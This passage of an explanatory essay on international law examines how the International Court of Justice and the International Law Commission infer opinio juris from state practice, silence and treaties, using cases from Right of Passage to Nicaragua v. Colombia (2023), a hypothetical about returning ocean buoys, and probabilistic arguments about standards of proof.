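Soldiers had used the same route, but under an 1878 treaty between Britain and Portugal they could enter only on a formal request, except for a few purposes named in the treaties. Portugal pointed to 23 occasions in the 1880s when its troops had crossed without permission, but correspondence from the time undermined its argument. When the government of Bombay complained in 1890 about armed men crossing without a request, the governor-general of Portuguese India answered that his troops never did so. A few months later his administration promised the strictest observance of the treaty. Both governments had therefore acknowledged in writing that a request was required, whether or not the troops had complied.

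Portugal also argued that the British had always granted permission. The ICJ replied that this made no difference, because having to ask is the opposite of passing as of right. The request mattered because it meant that the other side could refuse. A record of outcomes alone could not have distinguished the two practices, since soldiers and civilians both crossed whenever Portugal wanted them to.

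The Court found for Portugal on civilian passage by eleven votes to four and against it on military passage by eight to seven. One judge dissented, calling the distinction between the two "artificial and unfounded, in fact and in law" (International Court of Justice, 1960). But the Court also held, by nine votes to six, that India had not breached the right of passage in 1954, because its power to regulate the traffic allowed it to refuse passage at a time of such tension.

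The finding on civilians is harder to defend than the finding on troops. The Court cited no British official who said that Britain owed Portugal passage, and inferred acceptance from the length and uniformity of the practice and "all the circumstances". The British did require permission for soldiers, which gives the inference some support because it shows they knew how to keep a power of refusal when they wanted one. But they may have let civilians and goods through without permission because the traffic was too minor to justify the paperwork. In that case, the British required permission only where they cared about the traffic, and the lack of a requirement for civilians isn't evidence of a duty.

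### Fifteen boundaries in the North Sea

In the 1960s, Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands were dividing up the North Sea continental shelf, the shallow seabed off their coasts. Denmark and the Netherlands wanted to use equidistance lines, on which every point is equally far from the nearest points of the two neighboring coasts. Because Germany's coast curves inward between the other two countries, the lines from either end would have bent toward each other and left Germany with a small wedge of seabed.

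The 1958 Geneva Convention on the Continental Shelf required its parties to settle continental shelf boundaries by agreement or, failing that, to use equidistance unless special circumstances justified another line. The treaty did not bind Germany, so Denmark and the Netherlands argued that equidistance had become custom. They cited about fifteen cases in which states had used it or planned to.

The International Court of Justice (1969) gave these cases little weight for several reasons. More than half of the states concerned were or soon became parties to the convention, so they were presumably applying the treaty. Nobody knew why the others had chosen equidistance, and the Court found "not a shred of evidence" that they believed custom required it. States also have practical reasons to choose the method, since a cartographer can draw the line from a chart. Finally, almost all the cases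 involved countries that face each other across water, whereas Germany and its neighbors lie side by side, an arrangement in which equidistance can distort the result far more.

The Court required a settled practice, carried out in a way that is evidence of a belief that the law demands it. Even many more examples would not have been enough, because "the frequency, or even habitual character of the acts" does not establish that belief. The Court gave diplomatic ceremony as its example and quoted the *Lotus* passage on abstention, which it said applied almost word for word.

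The treaty let states opt out of the equidistance article by making reservations, but not out of the first three articles, which cover what the shelf is and what rights a coastal state has there. Because a state can't exempt itself from general custom whenever it likes, the Court inferred that the drafters had regarded the first three articles as existing or emerging custom, but not the equidistance article. A permitted opt-out is useful evidence because it shows how a group classified a rule before a dispute gave anyone a reason to argue for a particular classification.

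Germany eventually obtained most of the extra area it wanted, according to Sovereign Limits' *The North Sea Continental Shelf Cases*. Panagis and Tzanakopoulos, in *North Sea Continental Shelf*, call the judgment a cause célèbre even though it was "not particularly illuminating" on maritime boundaries.

Setting aside the conduct of treaty parties leaves less usable practice as more states join the treaty. If 150 of 190 states join and follow it faithfully, only 40 are left whose conduct can show that the rule also exists outside the treaty. The Court partly allowed for this by saying that very wide and representative participation in a treaty might be enough by itself, if it included the states whose interests the rule specially affected. It found participation in the Geneva Convention "respectable" but not wide enough.

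### When states break the rule

In the early 1980s the United States laid mines in and around Nicaraguan ports and supported the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. Nicaragua sued. The United States had accepted the ICJ's jurisdiction with a reservation that prevented the Court from applying the UN Charter and other multilateral treaties, so the Court had to decide whether custom prohibits force and intervention.

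State practice was much less consistent in this case than in the earlier ones. Governments had often helped rebels in other countries, and the International Court of Justice (1986) admitted that violations of the principle of non-intervention were "not infrequent". The Court examined how states had treated these episodes to decide whether they showed that no rule existed, or that states had replaced it with a right to support a worthy opposition movement. Under the test it applied, a breach weakens a rule only if states take the breach as a sign of a new rule.

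American officials had given several reasons for intervening in other countries, such as a government's ideology, its level of armament or its foreign policy. The ICJ classed these as statements of policy, because the officials had not claimed that international law gave them a right to intervene on such grounds. When the United States made a legal argument about Nicaragua, it relied only on collective self-defense, an established exception to the ban on force. No state had claimed a new right of intervention, and the Court said it had no authority to attribute to states legal views they did not put forward themselves, so no new right had formed.

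Even if governments plead self-defense only because it is the easiest excuse, their choice still shows which excuses they expect others to accept. A state that thought itself free to intervene for ideological reasons wouldn't need to describe its conduct as defense against an armed attack. The Court also thought that a state's failure to report its actions to the Security Council could be one sign that it didn't believe its own claim of self-defense. The UN Charter requires such reports, although custom does not.

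The Court's reasoning that a breach can confirm a rule covers only breaches that a state openly excuses. Lawyers sometimes extend it to hidden breaches, because a government that conceals its conduct seems to know the rule and expect condemnation. Hidden breaches are weaker evidence, however, because secrecy can have other motives. The United States gave no warning of the mines, but a warning would have told ships how to avoid them. Governments also keep operations secret to protect their agents or to avoid trouble with their own legislatures.

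The Court relied heavily on states' collective statements for positive evidence of acceptance. Both sides regarded the ban on force as customary law, but the judges held that a shared opinion is not enough unless practice confirms it. They then inferred *opinio juris*, "with all due caution", from states' consent to General Assembly resolutions, especially a 1970 declaration on friendly relations between states. The United States had called an earlier resolution on intervention a statement of political intention and not of law. It said nothing similar when the Assembly adopted the 1970 text, and the Court gave weight to that difference. The United States had withdrawn before this stage and lost on the main points.

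### Fifty years without a nuclear attack

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. In December 1994, the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons is ever lawful. Some of the 28 states that submitted written statements argued that this long and consistent record of non-use showed that nuclear-armed states felt legally obliged not to use the weapons.

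Other states, which argued that nuclear weapons were legal in some circumstances, explained the same record of non-use differently. They said they had always reserved the right to use the weapons in self-defense against an attack that threatened their vital interests, and had not used them because no such attack had come.

The International Court of Justice (1996) noted that states were "profoundly divided" over whether fifty years of not using nuclear weapons expressed *opinio juris*, and held that it therefore could not find *opinio juris*. It did not try to decide which explanation was true. Under the earlier formula, both explanations predict non-use in almost every year, so another decade of non-use would do little to distinguish them. A more informative case would be a crisis in which a nuclear power had a strong military reason to use the weapon and refused because it was illegal.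 The restraint of states without nuclear weapons is not evidence either way, because they have none to use.

Each year the General Assembly passed resolutions that condemned nuclear weapons as illegal or recalled earlier ones that did. The Court said that such resolutions can be evidence of *opinio juris*, depending on their content and on how states adopted them, but several of these had passed with substantial numbers of negative votes and abstentions. The Court also inferred that no specific rule against the weapons existed when the first resolution passed in 1961, because the Assembly had applied general rules of warfare to them. If a specific rule had existed, the Assembly could simply have cited it.

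The Court also considered protocols to regional treaties that created nuclear-free zones. In these protocols, nuclear powers had promised not to attack the countries inside the zones, but had reserved the right to reconsider in certain circumstances. The other parties did not object to those reservations. The Court concluded that a rule against using nuclear weapons might be emerging, but that some states' continuing reliance on nuclear deterrence was hindering it.

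The general customary rules of war apply to nuclear weapons even without a specific prohibition, including the rule against weapons that cannot distinguish between civilians and soldiers. The International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996* (1996) records the judges' finding that using nuclear weapons would "generally be contrary" to those rules, though they left open the extreme case in which a state's survival is at stake. States that wanted an outright ban later wrote the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which Peace and Health Blog's *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice on nuclear weapons* (2026) traces back to the Court's findings. The treaty entered into force in 2021, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

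### Where the decisions pull against each other

The Court issued the most generous of these decisions in 1960, when it inferred acceptance as law from a long and uniform practice. In 1969, in one of the strictest, it said that even habitual conduct was not enough. The 1960 case concerned a much older practice, in India, which the judges could compare with the rules for troops. Still, it is hard to see why 125 years of habit should prove a duty if habit doesn't, and the Court never said how long or how uniform a practice must be for the inference to be safe. In a 2023 judgment on the continental shelf, it again inferred acceptance from conduct.

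The decisions also set different standards of consistency. If the Court had required in 1986 the "constant and uniform usage" it required of Colombia, the rule against intervention would probably have failed. The best reason for the difference is that Latin American states had contradicted one another in both their official views and their conduct, while states that intervened abroad rarely claimed a general right to do so.

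The court gave General Assembly resolutions great weight against the United States and much less against the nuclear powers. The votes explain much of this difference, since the 1970 declaration had general support and several of the nuclear resolutions did not. The court accepted a ban that states often broke as law because they agreed in words that it was law. It did not find a customary ban on using nuclear weapons, despite an unbroken record of restraint, because states disagreed about the reason for that restraint.

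Silence is the least settled kind of evidence. In the *Lotus* case, the judges inferred nothing from governments' failure to prosecute, but took their failure to protest as a sign that they saw no violation. In the *Asylum* case, the Court said that even if the custom existed, it could not bind Peru, which had repudiated it by not ratifying two treaties. In the North Sea case, the Court called the reasons for not ratifying a treaty speculative.

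The decisions look more consistent in their results than in their wording. In the *Lotus*, *Asylum*, North Sea and nuclear cases, someone wanted to hold states to a rule they denied, and doubt about why states had followed a practice worked in favor of those denying the rule. In Nicaragua's case both sides accepted the basic prohibition, so less depended on proving it. *Right of Passage* doesn't fit the pattern, because India denied owing Portugal anything and still lost on civilian traffic. Six cases are too few to establish that the judges had a policy of resolving doubt in favor of unwilling states. But a test for custom that looks purely factual may also be a decision about which side should lose when the evidence is unclear.

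The table sets out the tests that these cases support and how each can mislead.

| Test | What to ask | Result in the cases | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival motive | Would courtesy, convenience, a treaty or self-interest produce the same conduct? | Counted against a custom in *Lotus*, *Asylum* and North Sea | Some other motive is nearly always available |
| Treatment of exceptions | When someone departs from the pattern, do others object or treat it as a breach? | No protests in *Lotus*, so no rule; departures did not count as a new right in Nicaragua, so the rule stood | Others may stay silent because little is at stake |
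| Requests for permission | Do those who benefit have to ask, and could the other side refuse? | No right of passage for troops, even if the British always agreed | Nobody may bother to require permission for harmless things |
| How deviation is justified | Does the state invoke an exception, claim a new right, or give only political reasons? | The United States pleaded self-defense, which confirmed the ban on force | The excuse may be insincere, and a hidden breach comes with none |
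| Disagreement about the reason for restraint | Do states, especially those able to act, agree on why they hold back? | No specific customary ban on nuclear weapons | A few powerful states can block a rule by giving another reason |

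## What counts as evidence of a sense of obligation?

In its *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018), the United Nations' International Law Commission tried to turn the scattered tests in these judgments into a method that a judge or government lawyer could follow. Of the sixteen conclusions, conclusion 3 covers assessing practice and acceptance separately, conclusion 9 covers the difference between acceptance and mere habit, and conclusion 10 covers the forms that evidence of acceptance can take.

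Suppose that over twenty years, 60 coastal states, spread across every region, have found 420 foreign research buoys that drifted ashore. The states paid to return 400 of them to their owners, and the other 20 were too badly damaged to send. Does customary law oblige a state that finds a foreign buoy to return it?

The figures establish a general practice, but they don't show why the finders sent the buoys back. Returning a buoy is cheap and polite, and a state that does it can hope to get its own buoys back. Under conclusion 9, if the finders think the law leaves them free to keep what they find, returning buoys is a habit, however regular, unless the rule itself gives states a choice. The Commission adds that a state doesn't have to point to a right when no rule prohibits what it is doing.

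### Can one document answer both questions?

Lawyers establish the two elements, practice and acceptance as law, separately because otherwise any regular practice would prove its own acceptance. Wood (2015), in *Third report on identification of customary international law*, went further and advised lawyers generally not to use the same evidence for both, which he called "double counting". He quoted Hugh Thirlway, a scholar of the sources of international law, who warned that using the same acts as both would bring back a theory with only one element.

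The danger of double counting is greatest with statements, because lawyers now generally accept that statements can count as practice. Suppose 50 governments declare that custom requires the return of buoys. A lawyer who counts the declarations both as practice and as acceptance could conclude that a rule exists even though nobody has ever returned a buoy.

Wood's draft of conclusion 3 said that separate ascertainment "generally requires an assessment of specific evidence for each element", but the Commission dropped "generally" and "specific". Its commentary allows the same material to serve for both elements, provided that the lawyer examines it in two distinct inquiries. For example, a national court might order officials to return a buoy because custom requires it. The order is an act of the state, and the court's reasons are evidence of what the state thinks the law is. On Mattei-Gentili's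 similar reading, a court must give separate reasons for each element but needn't find separate materials, since it can learn what governments think only from what they do and say.

This works for the judgment because the court's order and its reasoning are separate facts in one document. A bare declaration is harder to count as both practice and acceptance because it is only one fact. The Commission says that statements are often more useful as evidence of acceptance than as practice, and that there is no such thing as "instant custom". It is therefore safest to count the 50 declarations as evidence of acceptance and look elsewhere for the practice. Either can be examined first. For example, a lawyer can start with a text presented as a statement of the law and then check whether states behave accordingly.

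### What each kind of evidence can show

The Commission says that an express public statement about what custom requires, permits or forbids gives the "clearest indication" of acceptance. It doesn't rank every form of evidence, but its cautions about the other forms suggest a rough order.

| Evidence | What it can show | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Express statement that custom requires, permits or forbids something | The government's own legal position | An official made it casually or in the heat of the moment, or was too junior |
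| Protest that calls another state's conduct unlawful | The government holds others to the rule | The protest calls the conduct only unfriendly or regrettable |
| Published opinion of a government legal adviser | The legal reasoning available to the government | The government declined to follow the advice |
| Judgment of a national court | What the court thought international law required | The legislature reversed it, or officials didn't enforce it because they doubted that it fitted international law |
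| Legislation | What the state has chosen to do, and its legal view if it said that custom required the law | Most laws are political choices |
| Conduct alone | That a practice exists | Almost any other motive would explain it |

Protests rank high as evidence because they can show that a government applies the rule to others, whereas a government that merely follows a pattern may do so out of preference. The wording of a protest matters a good deal, since an owner that writes "you are obliged to return our buoy" has taken a legal position rather than made a request, as it would by writing "please return our buoy".

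Conduct ranks last as evidence, but some conduct is more informative than the rest. According to the Commission, practice that goes against a state's clear interests or burdens it heavily is more likely to reflect acceptance as law. For example, a navy that returns a rival's buoy full of valuable measurements gives up more than politeness usually requires. The inference isn't certain, since the navy may want a favor in return, but fewer motives other than obligation would explain the act.

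Statements can also prevent conduct from counting as evidence of a sense of obligation. States sometimes pay for damage to foreign diplomatic property *ex gratia*, expressly denying that they have to, and such payments do not establish a duty to pay, however many there are.

### When silence counts

When a state deliberately refrains from doing something, its inaction can be practice. Under conclusion 10, a state's failure to react over time to another state's practice may be evidence of acceptance, provided that it was in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. These conditions are meant to exclude silence that has nothing to do with the law.

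A state's silence about a practice can be evidence of a sense of obligation only if the state knew about the practice, or if the practice was so public that we can assume the state knew. If a coastguard puts a foreign state's buoy in a warehouse and tells nobody, that state's silence isn't evidence. Wood cites a scholar who thought that news of any state's conduct now crosses the world like "a ray of light". That seems too confident, since a ministry can easily miss public information.

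The silent state must also have had the time and ability to respond. In a dispute over Norwegian fishing limits, the International Court of Justice gave weight to more than sixty years of British silence. In a dispute over a boundary in the Gulf of Maine, a chamber of the same court found the conduct "too brief to have produced a legal effect".

Finally, the state must have had a reason to respond, usually because the practice harmed its rights or interests. Governments can't protest against everything they dislike. A state that ignores another's abstract claim about the law concedes less than one that stays silent while the other harms it by acting on the claim.

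A state that meets all these conditions may still have another explanation for its silence, as the Commission acknowledges. Political dependence is probably the hardest to exclude. A small country may know that a powerful neighbor has kept its buoy, want the buoy back, and say nothing because it is negotiating a loan. The conditions are better at ruling out ignorance and indifference than fear, so silence deserves more weight when the state could have complained safely.

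Silence is also better evidence that conduct is allowed than that it is required. Owners who repeatedly let finders keep buoys may accept that finders are entitled to keep them. But an owner's silence when a finder returns a buoy is almost no evidence that finders must return them, because nobody protests at getting property back. Wood cites a similar distinction by Krzysztof Skubiszewski, who thought mere toleration was enough when a claim imposed no duty on the silent state, but that a claim that did needed express consent or unequivocal acquiescence.

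### When a treaty explains the conduct

Suppose that many of these states have joined a convention that requires them to return buoys. A party that returns a buoy to another party may simply be complying with the convention. It may also believe that custom requires the same thing, but the Commission says that this belief needs proof.

The treaty obligation explains the return of a buoy only when the finder and the owner are both parties. The Commission therefore gives particular value to what parties do toward non-parties, and to what non-parties do toward parties or one another. If a state follows a treaty rule that doesn't bind it, this may be evidence of acceptance "in the absence of any explanation to the contrary". But there may well be such an explanation. For example, a port authority might return every buoy under one procedure because checking who has joined the convention is more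 work than posting the buoy.

The wording of a treaty can be evidence that states already considered a rule binding. In the Genocide Convention of 1948, the parties "confirm" that genocide is a crime under international law, which suggests that they thought it already was one. Even then, a lawyer has to check that state practice supports the claim and that the law hasn't changed since. A clause repeated in dozens of bilateral treaties is much weaker evidence, since states may have written it into each treaty because no general rule existed.

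As in the North Sea case, this approach leaves little conduct to study once almost every state has joined a treaty. In a footnote, the Commission acknowledges a "particular difficulty" when such a treaty didn't claim to declare existing law, but offers no solution. Lawyers then have to rely mainly on what the parties say, such as whether they tell a state outside the treaty that it has the same duty. Without such statements, even perfect compliance with the treaty doesn't show that a custom exists.

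### Whose acceptance matters

If only the finders thought they had a duty, the owners might still regard each return as a kindness. This is why the Commission looks for acceptance on both sides. The judgment it cites seems to require less. In its 1986 decision on Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice said that *either* the states taking the action *or* others able to react must have shown by their behavior that they believed in the rule. The Commission's version is easier to defend for a rule that gives one state a duty and another a corresponding right, since the rule affects both.

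Acceptance must be broad and representative, with little or no objection, but it doesn't have to be unanimous. For the practice, a lawyer must consider whether the states most concerned with the subject have taken part, such as coastal states for a rule about navigation. The Commission says that their power is irrelevant to this. Local custom is stricter, because every state it is supposed to bind must have accepted it. Companies, armed groups and charities can prompt governments to take a position, but their own beliefs don't count. An oceanographic institute's claim that it has a right to its buoys is evidence only if a government takes it up.

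### One practice with changing evidence

The table applies the method to the buoys. Each row changes one piece of evidence and otherwise keeps the situation in the row above.

| New evidence | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 60 states returned 400 of 420 buoys and gave no reasons | Usage only | There is a general practice, but convenience or courtesy would explain it |
| The finders' letters call each return a courtesy | No duty | There is now positive evidence against acceptance |
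| The letters say instead that international law requires the return | Not yet proven | The finders accept a duty, but the owners' view is unknown |
| The owners had claimed the buoys as a legal right | Customary duty probable | Both sides treat the return as legally owed |
| All the finders and owners had joined a treaty that requires returns | Unproven | "International law" in the letters may just mean the treaty |
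| Twelve of the finders had not joined after all, and had returned 57 of the 60 buoys they found | Probable again | The treaty didn't bind these twelve, though they still need to be reasonably representative |
| Another finder deliberately keeps a buoy, and the owner says nothing | No change yet | The owner may not know |
| The owner had known for five years and badly needed the buoy | Slightly weaker | The silence now counts, and several more like it could defeat the rule |
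| The owner had in fact protested that keeping the buoy was unlawful, and the finder replied that the duty doesn't cover military buoys | Stronger | Both accept the duty and disagree about its scope |

The verdict changes repeatedly, although the number of returned buoys stays almost the same throughout. In the treaty row, everyone's conduct and words stay the same, and the verdict changes only because there is a new explanation for them.

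"Probable" and "slightly weaker" are judgments, and another lawyer could reasonably judge differently. The Commission doesn't say how many letters are enough, and it gives no formula for weighing one owner's silence against twelve non-parties' returns. It requires a careful assessment in context, which is sensible, but two careful people could still disagree and have no rule for settling it.

### Inferring expectations from criticism and excuses

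Mattei-Gentili tries to make the reasoning more explicit by using a different kind of inference for each element. Induction establishes the practice. Finders have returned 400 buoys, so one can conclude that states generally return them. Inference to the best explanation then establishes why states follow the practice, by asking which hypothesis best accounts for the facts that need explaining.

For him, those facts are mainly criticism and justification. Governments object when others break a pattern, and defend their own conduct by appealing to what the community of states expects. If returning buoys were only a habit, it would be odd for a government that kept one to explain why it had the right to do so. He concludes that shared normative expectations, which he equates with *opinio juris*, explain such reactions more fully than self-interest or political prudence.

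Self-interest predicts more of these reactions than he allows. An owner that wants its buoy back will complain whether or not it believes in a rule, and a finder that wants to avoid a quarrel will offer an excuse, so such exchanges do little to distinguish the two hypotheses. Criticism of the finder by a country with no buoys of its own would be more informative, as would the same complaint by the owner against a close ally. If the finder admitted fault and paid compensation without any pressure, that would be better evidence still.

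If finders return buoys out of prudence, because they fear the owners, they should return them more often when the owner is powerful. Suppose they return 98 percent of powerful states' buoys and 60 percent of weak states' buoys. Fear, unlike a general expectation that buoys be returned, would explain that gap. If both rates were about 95 percent, fear would be a much poorer explanation. Since a government may accept a rule that happens to suit it, a court has to compare the norm with self-interest alone or prudence alone as explanations of the conduct.

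Courtesy is a more serious problem for the proposal, because people also criticize rudeness and make excuses for it. Mattei-Gentili accepts that nothing in a customary norm itself makes it legal. On his account, it becomes law by meeting a legal system's criteria for membership, one of which is recognition by courts. But a court deciding whether to recognize a norm needs some way to exclude good manners. He suggests that long and consistent practice tends to indicate more than courtesy, yet diplomatic ceremony is both old and extremely consistent. The evidence preferred in conclusion 10 is better for distinguishing law from courtesy, because a government that calls conduct "unlawful" or demands compensation as a right is invoking a legal norm.

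### How sure does a court need to be?

The best available explanation may still be a bad one. Mattei-Gentili recognizes this and adds a standard of proof, which the International Court of Justice has never clearly set for custom. He proposes that a court should find a customary norm when the evidence as a whole makes its existence more probable than not. The evidence must also support a coherent account that meets four requirements:

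1. It draws on states from different regions, legal systems and levels of development.
2. It gives particular weight to the states that the norm affects most directly.
3. It explains departures from the pattern as well as conformity, either as violations that drew criticism or as cases the norm didn't cover.
4. It includes criticism, justification or enforcement, and not only regular behavior.

In a footnote, he says that a court should consider only the two hypotheses that the parties put forward. This is harmless if one side argues that a norm exists and the other that none does, but it can lead to a wrong result if the second side names a particular motive. Suppose a judge gives a probability of 0.40 to a norm about buoys, 0.35 to self-interest alone and 0.25 to prudence alone. The norm is the most likely single explanation, but there is a 60 percent chance that it doesn't exist. If the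 respondent argues only self-interest and the judge ignores prudence, the norm's probability becomes 0.40/(0.40 + 0.35), or about 0.53. That is more than half, so the court would impose a duty only because the respondent didn't argue prudence.

A similar problem arises if a court applies the standard to each element separately. If the probability of a general practice is 0.7 and the probability of acceptance given that practice is 0.6, both exceed 0.5, but the probability of having both elements is 0.42. Mattei-Gentili avoids this by applying the standard to the norm as a whole, so a court that gives separate reasons for the two elements shouldn't test each one against 0.5.

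The threshold itself also needs a defense. Let *p* be the probability that the norm exists, *F* the cost of declaring a norm that doesn't exist, and *M* the cost of missing one that does. Declaring the norm has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, and refusing to declare it has an expected cost of *pM*. Declaring it is better when

*p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*)

"More probable than not" is therefore the right standard only if wrongly imposing a duty is exactly as bad as missing one. If it is three times as bad, the threshold rises to 0.75. Mattei-Gentili leaves open whether rules on the use of force should face a higher threshold than rules of diplomatic protocol, because the answer depends on a judgment about how bad each error would be. The Commission likewise set aside the general question of who bears the burden of proof. Two judges could follow all of the Commission's conclusions, agree that the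 duty to return buoys has a probability of 0.6, and still reach opposite verdicts because they apply different thresholds.

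## Do courts follow the method they announce?

In 2023, five years after the International Law Commission adopted its conclusions, the ICJ decided a case in which most of the evidence concerned something that states had refrained from doing. Critics think the Court inferred from the abstention itself that states felt legally bound to abstain, an inference the *Lotus* judges had rejected. One might have expected the Court to follow the Commission's method closely, since Worster's *The Application of Logic and Reason in CIL Identification and Interpretation* points out that the Commission's special rapporteur relied almost exclusively on the case law of the ICJ and other courts.

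### Nicaragua's claim to seabed near Colombia

In *Question of the Delimitation of the Continental Shelf between Nicaragua and Colombia* (2023), the two states disputed rights to seabed in the western Caribbean before the International Court of Justice. Every coastal state has rights over the seabed out to 200 nautical miles (370 kilometers) from its coast, whatever the geology. If its land mass continues underwater beyond that distance, the state can also claim an extended continental shelf, up to certain limits. Nicaragua argued that its extended shelf reached far enough east to come within 200 nautical miles of Colombia's coast, where Colombia already had rights based on distance.

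In October 2022 the International Court of Justice told Nicaragua and Colombia to argue points of law rather than geology, mainly whether one state's extended shelf may reach within 200 nautical miles of another state's coast. If it may not, the two states had no overlapping shelf for the Court to divide. Colombia has never joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, so the Court had to answer the question under customary international law.

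The main evidence came from the Commission on the Limits of the Continental Shelf, an expert body to which parties to the convention submit the outer limits of their extended shelves. The International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 13 July 2023* (2023) reports Colombia's count of 93 submissions, 38 of which Colombia treated as irrelevant because they could not overlap with a neighbor's 200-mile zone. In 51 of the other 55, by the same count, the state had stopped short of the neighbor's zone.

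The Court took this restraint as a sign of *opinio juris*, though it conceded that the restraint might have been "motivated in part by considerations other than a sense of legal obligation". It added that the affected neighbors had objected to the few encroaching claims, and that it knew of no such claim by a state outside the convention. The Court held that the practice could express *opinio juris* because it was widespread and long-standing, and concluded that an extended shelf may not enter another state's 200 miles.

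Mixed motives alone would not defeat the rule, because the Commission allows other motives as long as a sense of obligation is among them. But the Court cited no statement by any state to show that a sense of obligation played any part.

The judges rejected Nicaragua's two main requests by thirteen votes to four, and a third, about some small islands, by twelve to five. Fewer judges supported the Court's reasoning than these votes suggest. Judge Xue Hanqin voted with the majority but found the Court's treatment of custom unpersuasive. She rejected Nicaragua's requests because she doubted its geological evidence and thought its claim would cut Colombia's islands off from the mainland.

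### Why states might have held back

Nicaragua had a simpler explanation for the restraint. The expert body doesn't consider a submission if the area is disputed, so a government that claims seabed near a neighbor may get no answer. A government loses little by leaving out the contested part, since a submission doesn't fix its position on its boundaries. Xue added that almost a third of the states that held back had already agreed on boundaries with their neighbors. The Maldives had reportedly promised Mauritius not to claim seabed within 200 miles of Mauritius's coast, but claimed some when the two went to court.

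Judge Peter Tomka, a former president of the Court, dissented sharply, complaining that the majority had given state practice a single paragraph, had identified no expression of *opinio juris*, and had ignored practice on the other side. According to Somani, in *The ICJ's Judgment in Nicaragua v. Colombia*, he discussed contrary claims that up to 20 states had made in submissions or before courts and tribunals. Tomka also asked why, if the rule already existed, the Court had not dismissed Nicaragua's claim in 2012, in an earlier case between the two states. Alexianu (2023), in *The Nicaragua v. Colombia Continental Shelf Judgment*, thinks this last complaint is unfair because courts sensibly put off hard questions about custom when they can. That answers the complaint about delay but doesn't address the one about evidence.

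*Separate opinion of Judge Iwasawa*, by one of the thirteen, defends the inference more fully than the judgment does. Iwasawa argued that states don't usually limit themselves when they think they have a right, so if they hold back against their own interests in a matter that international law governs, one may presume that they feel bound. He called Nicaragua's explanation speculation and noted that both sides had agreed that practice can sometimes be evidence of acceptance. Colombia's lawyer on this point was Michael Wood, who as the Commission's special rapporteur had warned against double counting.

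Somani objects that on this reasoning a state could lose a right merely by not using it. The presumption also applies only if restraint goes against a state's interests, but the filing procedure gives states an interest in restraint.

Iwasawa's better evidence is what some governments wrote in their submissions. Indonesia listed the 200-mile shelf of Australia's Christmas Island as a "constraint" on its own limit, which sounds like a legal position. Ecuador wrote that it had acted with great caution so as not to prejudice Peru's limits, but a government that only wanted to avoid a quarrel could have written the same. Iwasawa quotes three submissions, a small number compared with 51, though he offers them as illustrations.

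He also relied on the neighbors' protests. Xue had reviewed the responses to the four encroaching submissions and found none that objected on principle to an extended shelf inside another state's 200 miles. The neighbors generally stressed that the states concerned needed to agree on a boundary. A government that asks for a boundary treats the other state's claim as one to be weighed against its own, which is closer to Nicaragua's view of the law than to Colombia's.

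The count of 51 out of 55 settles less than it seems to. Suppose that 97 percent of submissions would show restraint if states believed in the rule, and that convenience alone would produce restraint in 80 percent. The record then multiplies the odds that states believed in the rule by

(0.97/0.80)⁵¹ × (0.03/0.20)⁴ ≈ 9.4

If convenience alone would produce restraint in 90 percent of submissions, the factor falls to about 0.37, and the same record counts against the rule. These percentages are invented, and the submissions weren't independent, since some states filed more than one. But the inference depends heavily on the strength of the procedural incentive, which the Court did not try to estimate.

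Judge Hilary Charlesworth dissented for another reason. She accepted that the practice was general and that legal conviction lay behind it, but she thought states refrained from claiming the seabed because they believed the principles for dividing overlapping areas would eventually deny it to them. On that view, an exceptional case could turn out differently, so the Court should have heard the rest of Nicaragua's arguments. Even conduct that expresses a sense of obligation can therefore be consistent with more than one rule.

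### Did the practice decide the case?

Alexianu suggests that the Court relied on practice less than the critics assume. The Court spent nine paragraphs on the structure of the law of the sea before its one paragraph on practice. Within 200 miles, a coastal state has an exclusive economic zone, with sole rights to the resources of both water and seabed. The convention requires states to pay an international authority when they exploit minerals on their continental shelf beyond 200 miles. The Court inferred that the drafters expected such shelves to extend into the deep seabed, which belongs to no state, and saw no purpose in the payment if the shelf extended into a neighbor's zone instead.

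On this reading, the Court first deduced a likely rule from accepted ones and then checked it against what states do. This is the most favorable reading of the ruling, because a rule that follows from others needs less support from state conduct. But the premises were disputed. Patrick Robinson, the Jamaican judge, argued in dissent that geology and distance are equal grounds for claiming a shelf, and that the payment article applies to any exploitation beyond 200 miles. The possibility that claims on these two grounds could overlap apparently never came up at the conference that drafted the convention. Tribunals in two Bay of Bengal cases had also left small "grey areas" where one state has the seabed and another the water above it, although the Court dismissed these as side effects of drawing a boundary.

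The Court supported its inference by quoting a 1984 judgment about the Gulf of Maine, in which one of its chambers referred to "induction based on the analysis of a sufficiently extensive and convincing practice". Worster's longer quotation of the sentence continues with "and not by deduction from preconceived ideas". If Alexianu is right, the Court left out the part of the sentence that weakened its case.

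Later commentary has been mostly critical. In *A critical Analysis of the ICJ's Identification of Customary International Law*, Kong and Chen (2025) conclude that the Court did not apply the two-element approach and in effect rewrote the convention. In *Comments on the ICJ Judgment on Delimitation of the Continental Shelf*, Kamiński and Natorski (2025) call the decision crucial but controversial. The decision matters well beyond the Caribbean because, as Alexianu explains, the rule would help China against Vietnam around the Paracel Islands and hurt it against Japan in the East China Sea.

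### Can strong practice make up for weak evidence of belief?

Some scholars think the two elements were never as separate as the Commission's method requires. In a 1987 article, "Custom on a Sliding Scale", the American lawyer Frederic Kirgis proposed that strong evidence of one can make up for weak evidence of the other. A court would need little proof that states feel bound by a rule if they follow it very consistently, and little proof that they follow it if they clearly affirm it.

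Let *p* be the strength of the evidence of practice and *o* the strength of the evidence of acceptance, each between 0 and 1. The two-element method requires both *p* and *o* to reach some threshold, say 0.5, while a simple sliding scale requires only that *p* + *o* reach 1. The scores below are invented.

| Pattern | *p* | *o* | Two elements | Simple sliding scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ban that states often break but firmly affirm | 0.4 | 0.9 | No rule | Rule |
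| Widespread restraint with unclear motives | 0.9 | 0.3 | No rule | Rule |
| Red carpets for visiting presidents | 1.0 | 0.0 | No rule | Rule |

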